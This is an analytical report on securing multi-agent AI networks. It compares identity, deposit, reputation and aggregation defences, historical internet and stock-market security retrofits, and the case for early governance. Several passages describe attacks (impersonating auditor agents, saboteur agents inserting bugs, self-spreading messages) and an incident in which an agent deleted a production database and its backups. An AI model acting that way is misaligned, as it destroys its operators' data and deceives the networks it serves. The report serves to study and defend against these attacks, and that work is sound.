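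| Defence | How attackers get round it | Cost to privacy | Cost to open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Use shell companies, stolen accounts or hijacked agents | High, unless a proof hides the owner's name | High for people without accepted documents |
| Deposits | Spend more, or avoid detection | Low | High for people with little money |
| Signed records | Hijack the signer, or get an honest agent to reword the message | High, because records show who dealt with whom | Low |
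| Independence checks | Make accounts look unrelated | High if agents must reveal their owners | Moderate |
| Track records | Behave well until a lie pays enough | High, because histories last for years | High for newcomers |
| Robust aggregation | Give plausible wrong answers, or add too many accounts | Low | Low |

Verified identity ties each agent to a person or company that someone has checked. Many systems lack even a basic version of this. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes workflows that recognise an agent only by its position, so any program answering from that position passes for the agent. In 45 recorded runs, agents repeated failed calls without checking that the same program was answering. The four generals' method would fail there because it assumes that everyone knows who sent each message.

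*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes to link every agent to a verified legal entity through a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. An owner could prove it had passed an identity check without giving its name to every agent it meets. The proposal expects the real-world cost of passing the check to deter Sybil attacks, which is a plausible argument but not an experimental result.

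Verifying a company does not limit how many agents it runs, so if a verified company operates 1,000 agents, the network has to count them as one party when it takes a vote. The network also has to be clear about what it relies on to establish identity. Douceur points out that some older systems used internet addresses as identities, and that an unrelated change to how computers get their addresses could undermine those systems. Email or code-hosting accounts would be a weak basis for identity today, since some Mythos 5 instances used GitHub accounts that other instances had created.

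A deposit makes each identity cost money without revealing who owns it. It also avoids the weakness of computing tests, because an attacker can't reuse money that is locked up. With a deposit of $100, an attacker needs $5,000 to keep 50 accounts, but gets the money back if it isn't caught. If the network catches one attack in ten, the expected loss is only $500. The network could instead assign votes in proportion to deposits, so that splitting a deposit between accounts gains nothing, but then wealthy participants have the most votes.

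Language-model agents have used similar penalties in contracts, both in CoopEval and in Ng and Shen's market. Those experiments were about cheating between trading partners and had mixed results. They do not show whether deposits deter fake identities.

Signed records of origin prevent a sender from denying what it said and show whether anyone altered the message. They would expose an impostor in a workflow that checked them, but they would not have exposed the false auditors, who sent their own messages under their own account names. *Binding Agent ID* would extend such records to data by proving which server the data came from. That would stop someone from forging a shop's price page, but the shop could still list a false price. After its attacks, Microsoft Research recommended records of origin but did not test them.

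### Which witnesses should count?

Independence checks test whether several witnesses are really separate. They could have exposed the false auditors by showing that all three had the same owner. Timing was another clue, since one victim heard from all three accounts within eight seconds. An attacker can easily space out its messages, though, and Microsoft's attacker had already varied their wording. Microsoft Research also suggests such checks, again without testing them.

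Honest witnesses can also make correlated errors. If the errors of five agents have a correlation of 0.5, the agents are worth only about 1.7 independent ones under the formula for correlated failures. A network could give them less weight without accusing anyone of lying. But it would need to know which models and sources they use, and some firms would not want to disclose that.

A network can use track records to give more weight to agents that have been right before. This works against a source that lies often, like the scout in Anthropic's experiment, but not against one that lies only when the stakes are high. For example, a seller could deliver 99 orders worth $1 each and then cheat on one worth $1,000. An attacker can also have its fake accounts give one another good reviews, borrow another agent's reputation, as in the false accusation, or abandon a bad record and start again with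 a new identity. To prevent attackers from starting again, a network must give newcomers little trust, which also holds back honest newcomers. The agents in CoopEval also often misread the records they saw.

Robust aggregation limits how much any one answer can affect the result, as the median did with the price of the shoes. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun et al., 2026) compared two such methods in a network of seven agents. Four ran on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one was hostile and always claimed to be 100% confident. The first method gave more weight to confident agents. In the second, each agent scored its peers' answers itself, discarded up to three that scored lower than its own, then revised its answer. The table shows how the strong agents' accuracy changed when every agent could message every other.

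| Questions | Weighting by senders' confidence | Scoring by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |

Scoring by receivers prevented a collapse, but it did not make the strong agents more accurate. An operator who knew which agents were strong could have asked one of them and skipped the discussion. The method also requires 49 language model calls for seven agents over three rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once.

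The method treats the two weaker agents as possibly faulty too, so it allows for three bad members out of seven. This exceeds the classical limit of two without contradicting it, because the agents can partly check the answers themselves and do not have to reach exact agreement. They would have no such advantage when judging whether an audit is genuine. A hostile agent could also give wrong answers that the receivers' own model tends to accept.

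### Which teams survive a bad member?

Studies disagree about which team structure copes best with faults. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that in experiments by Huang and colleagues, first published in 2024, faulty agents cut a hierarchical team's performance by 5.5%. The drop was 10.5% for a second structure and 23.7% for a linear team, in which each agent passes its work to the next.

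In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) suspected that linear teams did badly because no agent could correct mistakes. They built a linear software team and told its engineer to insert subtle bugs. Using the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, the team solved 160 of 164 short coding problems with an honest engineer and 72 with the saboteur. When they let a reviewer report bugs to a final agent that could fix them, the team solved 159 despite the saboteur.

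Larger models were generally better at sabotaging the code, but they were also better at repairing it. The smallest Qwen model did no extra damage when told to sabotage the code, because it failed most of the problems anyway. McAllister and colleagues compromised only the engineer. If the saboteur had been in the final role, no later agent could have undone the damage. They also used no model larger than 27 billion parameters and only short tasks, and bugs may be harder to catch in a large codebase.

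*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studied faults in the messages between agents and found that hierarchy did not help. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The flat teams had a second, direct route for the evidence that later agents needed. When messages failed to arrive, switching from a sequential to a flat team rescued 584 failed runs and caused no new failures.

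The second route mostly prevented failures that were easy to notice. In the runs where the researchers could classify every failure, 51.6% of the flat teams' failures were silent, compared with about 18% for the other teams. But the flat teams failed much less often, so about 17% of runs ended in silent failure in all three structures. An operator who looked only at the success rate would miss that silent failures had barely declined.

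Different studies can also use the word "hierarchical" to mean different things. A manager helps if it compares several reports, but not if it is the only route for a message that goes missing. It seems to matter more whether information has a second route and whether an honest agent can correct the final result.

More connections can provide such routes. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams generally became more resilient as they gained agents and links. However, the same links can carry a self-spreading attack, so extra routes are safer for sending evidence that the recipient can check than instructions that it will follow.

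## What happened when earlier networks added security late?

If agent networks grow before anyone secures them, operators will have to retrofit protections such as verified identities onto systems that people already depend on. Regulators approved one such retrofit for the US stock market five weeks after the crash that prompted it, but one for the internet had reached only 7% of domain names 28 years after its first standard.

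| Network | Original design choice | Weakness public by | Main fix | Adoption now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet routing | Networks believe one another's claims about which addresses they can reach | 1997 | RPKI (2012) | 66% of IPv4 address blocks (July 2026) |
| Domain names | Computers accept unsigned answers | 1995 | DNSSEC (1997, in use at the top level since 2010) | 7% of domains (2025) |
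| Email | Senders can claim any address | 2001 | SPF (2006), DKIM (2007) and DMARC (2015) | 58% of popular domains, 37% with enforcement (August 2026) |
| The web | Pages travel as readable text | 1994 | HTTPS (1995) | 97% to over 99% of visits to public sites in Chrome (2025) |
| US stock markets | Each exchange has its own rules for a falling stock | May 2010 | Circuit breakers for single stocks (June 2010) | Nearly all listed stocks (2025) |

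Some engineers knew of these weaknesses before they became public, so the dates are approximate. The adoption figures also measure different things. A share of visits gives most weight to the busiest websites, while a share of domains counts every website equally, including abandoned ones.

### What the internet's fixes do

The internet's tens of thousands of networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. In April 1997, an error at one small provider drew in traffic meant for much of the internet, because other networks accepted its incorrect announcements. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) dates the architecture of the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) to 2012. RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a record of which network may announce it, so that other networks can reject announcements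 that contradict the record. According to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, 66% of address blocks in IPv4, the older and still common address format, had such a record in July 2026.

These records cover only the network where a route starts, so another network can still falsely claim to lie on the path to it. A newer type of record helps verify the path, but only 556 networks had one at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier, according to *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

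The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. DNS answers originally carried no signature, so an attacker could forge them. DNSSEC adds signatures, but it works only if the domain's owner signs its records and the user's resolver, the server that looks up names, checks them. CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, reports that 36% of users' lookups in 2025 went through a resolver that checks signatures, but that only 7% of domains were properly signed. Signed domains accounted for about 10% of the lookups that reached Cloudflare's large public resolver in September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026).

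Email needed three additions. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM adds a signature to each message. DMARC ties both checks to the sender address the reader sees, and lets the domain owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail. *The State of DMARC 2026* (Chenard, 2026) examined 99,310 of the most popular domains in August 2026 and found that 58.1% had a DMARC policy. Of those policies, 64.0% asked for quarantine or rejection, which covers 37% of all the domains examined. The rest only monitor. Less popular domains have less protection. *State of Email Authentication 2026* (DMARCguard, 2026) scanned 5.5 million domains and found that 30.4% had a policy and 12.8% enforced it.

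HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. It also requires the website to show a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the website controls its domain name.

### A game with two stable outcomes

A simple game shows how a network can remain unprotected even when everyone would be better off with protection. Suppose 100 companies share a network, and a protection costs each adopter 3. Each adopter gets 5 back, but only if at least 60 companies adopt. An adopter therefore gains 2 if enough others join and loses 3 if they don't, while a company that stays out gets 0.

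No adoption and full adoption are both equilibria, because a company that adopts alone loses 3 and a company that drops out when all the others have adopted gives up a gain of 2. No number in between is stable. If 70 companies have adopted, the other 30 gain by joining, and if 40 have adopted, all 40 gain by leaving.

A company that is unsure what the others will do should adopt only if it thinks the chance of reaching 60 adopters is above 3/5. (The 3/5 matches the 60% adoption threshold only by coincidence.) If the cost falls from 3 to 1, a chance above 1/5 is enough.

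There are several ways to start adoption in such a network. If the protection is worth 4 to a company even when no other company has it, even the first company is better off adopting. A penalty of more than 3 for staying out has the same effect. A sponsor could also promise to refund the cost to every adopter if fewer than 60 companies joined. No company could then lose by adopting, and if the promise persuaded everyone, the sponsor would pay nothing.

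The sharp threshold is a simplification. Real protections usually become more useful gradually as adoption spreads, and one large adopter can matter more than a thousand small ones.

### Benefits that don't depend on others

A website that adopts HTTPS protects its own visitors immediately, whatever other websites do. DNSSEC protects users only if the domain is signed and their resolver checks signatures, so the benefit to each side depends on the other's adoption. In a presentation on DNSSEC, APNIC (2025) reports that some internet providers have checked signatures for more than a decade, while others are switching the checks off and some see no clear case for them. HTTPS probably weakens the case further, because an impostor who uses a forged DNS answer to redirect users usually can't show a valid certificate.

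However, a private benefit was not enough to make HTTPS spread quickly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2015, two decades after HTTPS was released, only 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser used it. By about 2020, the share was 95–99%.

HTTPS offered websites much the same protection in 2020 as in 2015, but they could adopt it more cheaply and had more to lose by going without it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates in late 2015. Browsers also began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure", and Chrome applied the label to all such pages from 2018. Because these changes overlapped, the adoption figures cannot show how much each contributed.

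The websites that still lack HTTPS are better evidence that expense and difficulty affect adoption. A certificate is free and easy to get for a public website but complicated to get for a private address, such as the settings page of a home router, because many networks use the same private addresses. On Linux computers, 84% of all page loads used HTTPS, compared with nearly 97% of page loads from public websites.

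### Companies that can compel the rest

A browser maker can penalise websites that are slow to update their security. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use a signature method called P-256. Visitors to a website that depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Most websites would lose far more from the drop in visitors than they would spend on a new certificate, so nearly all will presumably switch.

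Large networks have similar influence over routing. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, published by the Latin American registry LACNIC, attributes most of the reduction in the spread of invalid routes to the biggest backbone providers rejecting them. A small network that signs its addresses can therefore gain protection even if most other small networks never check signatures.

A registry can also publish many of the signed records itself. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, reports that the share of China's routes with a signed record rose from 4% to 81% after the national registry began publishing records for the country's major internet providers. That raised coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%.

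Email shows the limits of such pressure. Valimail's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) lists requirements from Google, Microsoft and Yahoo among the reasons that DMARC is no longer optional. Valimail sells email security, but other figures fit its account. DMARC Report (2026) cites figures from the security company EasyDMARC showing that the number of domains with a valid DMARC policy rose from 523,921 in 2023 to 937,931 in 2026. More than half a million of those domains still have policies that only monitor. Google's rules for bulk senders accept such policies, so many companies appear to have done only what the rules required.

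Central control can also delay a retrofit. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that several national domains, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and Czechia, have automated part of DNSSEC signing. Domains such as .com need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, before they can do the same. Small differences between the national systems are holding up that approval, and .com alone has 42% of all domains.

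### Old and new versions together

All four internet fixes work alongside the old system. A network that checks routes with RPKI still accepts those without a signed record, so an early adopter loses no connections. If adopters could reach only each other, the first company to join would lose nearly all its traffic, and the retrofit might never start.

But the same compatibility lets others delay adoption. An unsigned route still works, so its owner feels no pressure to sign it. Networks could create that pressure by rejecting unsigned routes, but at current coverage this would cut off about a third of IPv4 address blocks.

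Chrome dealt with this problem by increasing the pressure on unencrypted sites in stages. In 2022, it gave users the option of a warning before any unencrypted connection. In 2026, it made the warning the default, first for users of an enhanced security mode and then for everyone. By then, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), nearly 95% of desktop users saw no such warning in a given week. In 2015, more than half of page loads were unencrypted, so if Chrome had made the warning the default then, users would probably have learned to click past it.

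### The cost of getting it wrong

Adopters often risk much more than the price of a certificate. According to Kentik, North Korea took the whole country's internet offline by making a mistake while signing its four blocks of addresses. An error in DNSSEC can make a website unreachable for users whose resolvers check signatures. A company with a strict DMARC policy can have its own invoices blocked if it forgets to list the service that sends them.

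In each case, the adopter suffers if it makes a mistake, while much of the benefit goes to others, such as customers who would otherwise receive a forged email. This probably explains why so many companies stop at monitoring.

Specialists can reduce this risk. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, found that 89.4% of domains using Microsoft 365 for email had a DMARC policy, after adjusting for the domains' popularity. The overall figure was 58.1%. Some of the gap may exist because better-run companies choose such services, but a company can also adopt a protection more easily when its supplier provides instructions or does part of the work.

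### A retrofit in five weeks

The fastest of the five retrofits followed the stock-market crash of May 6, 2010. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the crash to the US Senate two weeks later in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. The Dow Jones index, which tracks 30 large companies, fell 573 points in five minutes, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. One stock that had opened above $40 traded at a penny.

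Each exchange had its own way of handling a falling stock. The New York Stock Exchange switched from automated trading to a slower manual auction, while other exchanges continued at full speed. Some observers thought this sent sell orders to exchanges with fewer buyers and made the fall worse. Others thought the slowdown attracted buyers. Schapiro left the question open. One exchange cannot stop a sell-off by pausing alone, because traders can sell elsewhere.

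The following Monday, Schapiro met the leaders of six exchanges and of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The exchanges and FINRA proposed a common rule the week after, and the SEC (2010) approved it on June 10. The rule paused trading in an S&P 500 stock on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

The SEC extended the rule to more stocks in September 2010, and in 2012 it approved a more refined system, which became permanent only in 2019. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how that system works. If a large company's stock has traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes, exchanges must prevent trades below $23.75 or above $26.25. If buyers or sellers stay at one of these limits for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

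Stocks reached a limit 97,195 times in 2025, and 10,763 of those led to pauses. In the other cases, about nine in ten, trading returned to normal within 15 seconds. These figures show that the system is in constant use, but they don't measure how many crashes it prevented. The committee that published them also represents the exchanges that run the system.

### Which conditions matter most?

| Retrofit | Does an adopter benefit alone? | Can a few compel the rest? | Does it work alongside the old version? | Who bears most of the cost? | Speed |
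|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Hardly | Yes, the regulator | No, every exchange must pause | Exchanges and traders | Weeks |
| HTTPS | Yes | Yes, browser makers | Yes | Website owners, less so since certificates became free | Slow for 20 years, then fast |
| RPKI | Partly, because large networks check | Partly, through backbone providers and registries | Yes | Network operators | More than a decade |
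| DMARC | Partly, because large email providers check | Partly, through those providers | Yes | Domain owners | More than a decade |
| DNSSEC | Hardly | Not so far | Yes | Domain owners and internet providers | Decades |

The speed of these retrofits tracks most closely with whether someone could compel others to adopt them. An exchange gained little by adopting circuit breakers alone, and they could not coexist with the old rules, but a regulator could impose them on every exchange at once. A website could benefit from adopting HTTPS on its own from the beginning, but HTTPS spread quickly only after browsers pressured websites to use it and certificates became free. Compatibility with older systems cannot explain the differences between the four internet fixes, because all four had it.

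Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, and other differences may matter. The 2010 crash happened in public and caused immediate losses, and only a handful of exchanges had to agree on a fix. A forged DNS answer may go unnoticed by everyone but the attacker, and the fix depends on the owners of hundreds of millions of domains.

### Are these cases a fair sample?

All five networks grew large without the protection and survived long enough to get it, but this does not show that late security is generally good enough. The sample leaves out networks that collapsed because they were insecure, as well as those whose early protections worked so well that nobody had to fix them.

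But protections added early can also fail, as one did in the stock market on May 6, 2010. After the crash of October 1987, exchanges had introduced circuit breakers that would halt the whole market if the Dow fell far enough, with the first threshold at about 10%. The Dow fell at most 9.16% that day, so the breakers never triggered. They also relied on the wrong measure, because an index of 30 large companies is a poor guide to whether a smaller stock is trading at a penny.

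Experience led to a better circuit breaker design. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* acknowledges that the threshold was "rarely triggered", and Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility* reports that the SEC approved an update in 2012. The revised breakers first halt trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and they stopped the market on four days in March 2020.

DNSSEC's first standard also came fairly early, two years after a public account of the weakness, when the web was still small, but few domains adopted it. Other protections work for years and then become outdated, so a network that had them from the start would still need a retrofit. For example, Google is retiring P-256 keys as part of a move to stronger cryptography. Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) explains that Google is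 doing this because a powerful enough quantum computer could forge signatures.

These examples show that an early protection can be wrong, unused or temporary. Waiting can also cause harm, as people suffered from forged emails and diverted traffic for decades while the fixes spread. To compare early and late security properly, researchers would need similar networks that differed mainly in when they added it, and none of these five networks has such a counterpart.

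The stock market's newest protection is early and easy to revise. In August 2026, the SEC approved price limits for overnight trading on exchanges, which the exchanges expected to begin on December 6. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges adopted a 20% limit that smaller trading venues already used at night. The exchanges will collect data on how the limit works and then propose a permanent version.

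### How agents may differ

Agents should be easier to update than routers or mail servers, which belong to many organisations. A company can change the model or standing instructions of all its agents within hours. The few companies behind most agent traffic could also pressure the developers of other agents, the way browser makers put pressure on websites.

Updating agents quickly does not solve the adoption game, however. If a shop's agent demands proof of identity before most buyers' agents can provide it, the shop loses customers. Developers who add security to the protocols that agents use to communicate face the same problem. Fast updates can also spread mistakes, as North Korea's error did on a small scale. A faulty update from a supplier with millions of agents could make them all fail together.

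Damage can also spread faster among agents. Internet engineers could take decades to retrofit security because most attacks affected only some users at a time. A self-spreading attack on agents could compromise thousands of them within hours, faster than most companies can agree on a new standard.

The 2010 crash is the closest precedent, because automated trading turned a decline into a collapse within minutes. New rules took five weeks, which was very fast for rulemaking but too late to help anyone who traded that afternoon. Exchanges limited the harm by cancelling trades in 326 securities where the price was at least 60% away from its level before the collapse. This was unfair to some buyers, who had taken a risk while others were selling and then lost their gains. Operators of an agent network could also reverse payments, but they could not take back private data that an attacker had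 already copied.

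## Must governance be built into agent networks from the start?

Governance here means the rules that agents and their principals must follow and the means to enforce them. If a company postpones governance, thousands of others may come to depend on an insecure design, but if it acts early, it may guard against the wrong threat. The choice is hardest for protections that no company can add or change alone, such as a common way to prove whom an agent acts for.

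### The case for acting early

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents will need shared systems outside themselves as well as training, just as safe roads need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras as well as driving lessons. Their examples include IDs for agents, ways to link an agent to a legally responsible person, and tools to undo an agent's actions.

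Chan and colleagues warn that insecure systems of this kind could be hard to replace, because a company gains little by switching before the others do. Their example is internet routing. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took the site offline worldwide, and networks were still slow to secure routing afterward.

The cost of a change also grows with the number of users. Suppose each company on a network must spend $2,000 to support a new proof of identity. The total is $200,000 for 100 companies and $20 million for 10,000. Getting 10,000 companies to switch at about the same time is also harder.

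Some harms are also permanent. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a May 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database, including its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run such commands without asking. A rule requiring confirmation would have been easy to add beforehand, but adding it afterwards can only protect against future deletions.

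Anthropic ends its August 2026 account of experiments on groups of agents with a similar argument. It expects people to discover the conditions under which agents interact well either "deliberately and early" or, by default, in production, when interactions between agents far outnumber those between people. It prefers the early route because it sees no sign that the failures will fix themselves, and it thinks making each agent smarter or better aligned is not enough to produce coordination. This argument supports early research, but someone could accept it and still oppose early rules.

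Chopra also wants governance designed in early. He argues that current protocols let agents communicate but do nothing to stop them from all rushing to the same option. He proposes protocols that detect such a rush and offer alternatives before it causes a failure, and he would test them on simulated populations of millions of agents. The weakness of this plan is that anyone building such a simulation today has to guess how future agents will behave.

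### The case for waiting

Those who favour waiting mostly want to delay binding rules, or protections against threats that have not yet appeared. Even Chan and colleagues say that some infrastructure could be built later, such as tools that let agents make binding commitments, which are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. They take no position on what should come first overall.

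Hector de Rivoire, who works on AI policy at Microsoft, thinks most of the roughly 300 state-level acts on AI in the United States are not useful, according to LeMagIT's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft et Amazon alliés dans la sécurisation des I*. He prefers Singapore's approach of publishing guidelines and a catalogue of good practices. Microsoft sells agents, so it has an interest in light regulation, but any company that operates in many states would find it hard to follow hundreds of separate laws.

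Chris Harris of the security company DTEX told IT Brew that organisations will learn a lot from using agents and have to accept some risk, because otherwise their adversaries will do it first. His argument supports using agents before every threat is known, but not without keeping records, since an organisation that can't reconstruct a failure will learn little from it.

Early protections can also be wrong, including obvious ones such as making agents ask a person before each important step. *Back to the Future*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2026, warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login requests until they approve one. A protocol that required approval for every action could therefore produce a long record of approvals that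 is only weak evidence of consent.

An early standard may also favour the companies that write it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a large developer could design an ID or reputation system that does not recognise its competitors' agents, much as a restaurant today can't transfer its Yelp profile to Google. Companies funded by advertising might prefer protocols that make adverts hard for agents to block. But waiting to set a standard does not prevent this, because a protocol that spreads without a formal standard can give its owner just as much power.

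Finally, restrictions can block useful exchanges. For example, a limit on forwarding would stop the chain of questions between a shop, its supplier and a courier. Rules written for people can do this by accident. An agent with a legitimate purpose may be unable to open an email account because it has no phone number.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.

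Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than rely on predicting the future more accurately. That means keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs, and choosing designs whose mistakes come to light quickly and are cheap to repair. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision the "control cost".

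Suppose that two protocols both require agents to prove their identity. One accepts a single kind of proof, and every program on the network is written to use it. The other includes a field that states which kind of proof follows. If researchers find a flaw in the proof, every user of the first protocol has to change software at the same time, while users of the second can introduce a better proof alongside the old one. The second protocol is easier to fix, but it is only safe if the network eventually stops accepting the flawed proof, because attackers will otherwise keep choosing it.

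Collingridge's case studies included nuclear power, high-rise buildings and the space shuttle, which took a lot of time and money to build. Agents are much quicker to update, so most of the difficulty in controlling agent networks probably comes from getting companies to agree. Collingridge is less helpful on that problem because, as Genus and Stirling point out, he did not say how to decide who is affected by a technology or how to give those people real influence over it.

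Incident reporting can also help with the lack of early knowledge. Chan and colleagues propose a system in which both agents and people report incidents. An agent that receives a malicious message could report it even if the sender's developer never sees the damage. Keeping reports confidential, as the aviation industry does, would make companies less afraid of looking careless. The system would need a filter, because attackers could flood it with convincing false reports.

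### When does acting early pay?

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. It is only illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

Let *E* be the cost of building in a protection early, *q* the probability that the design fails, and *p* the probability that the threat arrives. If it arrives and the network has no working protection, the network pays *R* for a retrofit and suffers harm *H* in the meantime. Assume that a failed design prevents nothing. Waiting then costs *p*(*R* + *H*) on average, and acting early costs *E* + *pq*(*R* + *H*). Acting early is cheaper when

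*E* < *p*(1 − *q*)(*R* + *H*).

The table uses *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.4 and *E* = 10.

| *R* + *H* | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting early | Average loss that early action prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| 35 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |

At a cost of 10, early action is worthwhile in the second row but not the first. The break-even point is about 33.

Growth can move a network from one row to the other. If a retrofit costs 0.02 per company and the interim harm is 5, then *R* + *H* is 25 with 1,000 companies and 35 with 1,500. The designers therefore have to consider the network's size when the threat arrives rather than its current size.

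Evidence about threats matters just as much. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company might raise its estimate of the chance of further unauthorised coordination from 0.5 to 0.9. Early action would then prevent an average loss of 13.5 even if *R* + *H* is only 25. The chance that a self-spreading message will overrun a large public network is much harder to estimate because the attempts on Moltbook had little success.

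The case for waiting is stronger if a failed design does damage of its own. Suppose removing a bad standard costs 5. A 40% chance of failure then adds 2 to the average cost of acting early, raising it to 19 in the second row. Waiting now has the lower average cost in both rows.

A third option, in line with Collingridge's advice, is to spend 2 now on a place in the protocol for a future protection, which reduces *R* + *H* by 10 if the threat arrives. The average cost is 9.5 in the first row and 14.5 in the second, less than either waiting or building the full protection now. Building the full protection is cheapest only when *R* + *H* is above about 43. These figures depend on the assumed cost and saving, but they show that a network has options between building the full protection now and doing nothing.

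The company that designs a protocol may also put off governance when building it in early would be better for the network as a whole. If the company pays all of *E* but bears only a fifth of the later losses, early action is not worthwhile for it until *R* + *H* reaches about 167. Customers and other companies bear the rest but have no say in the design. This is an argument for outside pressure, from large customers or a regulator, even when everyone agrees about the risks.

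The model understates the case for early action because it assumes that a retrofit always works. DNSSEC, a security retrofit to the domain name system, still covers only a small share of domains after decades. The model also provides no way to weigh harms that money can't compensate for.

### How agent protocols added security

The two most prominent agent protocols provide a small test of these arguments. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI systems to tools and data. The first version of the specification had no standard method of authorisation, the step that determines what a program may do. According to LeMagIT, Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, told a conference session that MCP met an immediate need and was not designed to be secure. He also called it the best protocol currently available.

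A revision in March 2025 added optional authorisation based on OAuth, an existing standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without revealing their password. The revision generally expected each MCP server to issue its own access tokens, which programs present to gain access. In June 2025, another revision separated issuing tokens from accepting them, and required servers to check that a token was meant for them, so that a token for one service could not give access to another.

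Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, in April 2025. It supported ordinary web authentication from the start. Agents advertise their abilities in a file called an agent card, but Google didn't add the option to sign the card, which lets others detect a forgery, until July. In the versions published in 2025, neither protocol required an agent to prove which person or company was legally responsible for it.

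This history offers some support to both sides. MCP got a standard for authorisation within four months, much faster than any of the internet's retrofits, but its developers had to correct it within another three. If they had made the first version mandatory at launch, many companies would have built on a design that soon changed. But MCP spread quickly in the meantime. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public servers by December 2025, and revising the specification does not update them. A2A, which started with more than 50 partner companies, could offer authentication at launch because it borrowed existing methods, so adding some security early took very little time.

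Practice has lagged behind the specifications. NIST wrote in August 2026 that early uses of agents were repeating a familiar pattern of putting features before security. People commonly shared their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Developers also gave agents long-lived keys, which work for anyone who obtains them and often sit unprotected in files and logs.

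Better methods already exist for much of this. NIST lists standards that give each program its own identity, limit a token to one service, and make the holder prove that the token is its own. These are easier to apply inside a company than in a consumer market. A shop cannot control how its customers' agents identify themselves, and it may not notice that a visitor is an agent if the agent logs in with its principal's password. NIST says that work on credentials linking a consumer's agent to its principal is still in its early phases.

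Chains of agents are another open problem. In the shoe purchase, the woman's $100 limit should reach the payment agent, and no agent along the way should be able to raise it. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification intended to carry such limits through a chain. Bursztein calls for a verifiable mandate that states who the user is, what the user wants and the terms of the transaction. A mandate would help the payment agent reject a $500 charge, but it could not show that the shop had sent good shoes.

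De Rivoire adds that security controls are easy to imagine between two agents, but much harder to imagine for a fleet of 2,000 that interact on their own. Microsoft already uses 5,000 agents internally. Identity checks were mostly designed for one program requesting access from another, and they do not reveal when many authorised agents are jointly causing harm.

### What NIST did in 2026

NIST's public work on agent identity began on February 5, 2026, with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. Twelve days later, NIST launched its broader *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), promising research, support for open protocols, and voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards.

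Companies broadly agreed that agents need identities. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request on the security of agents. Okta, Cloudflare and others wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials and narrow permissions that operators could withdraw at machine speed. The respondents agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines were a good foundation but did not fully cover agents. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so they have a commercial interest in this position.

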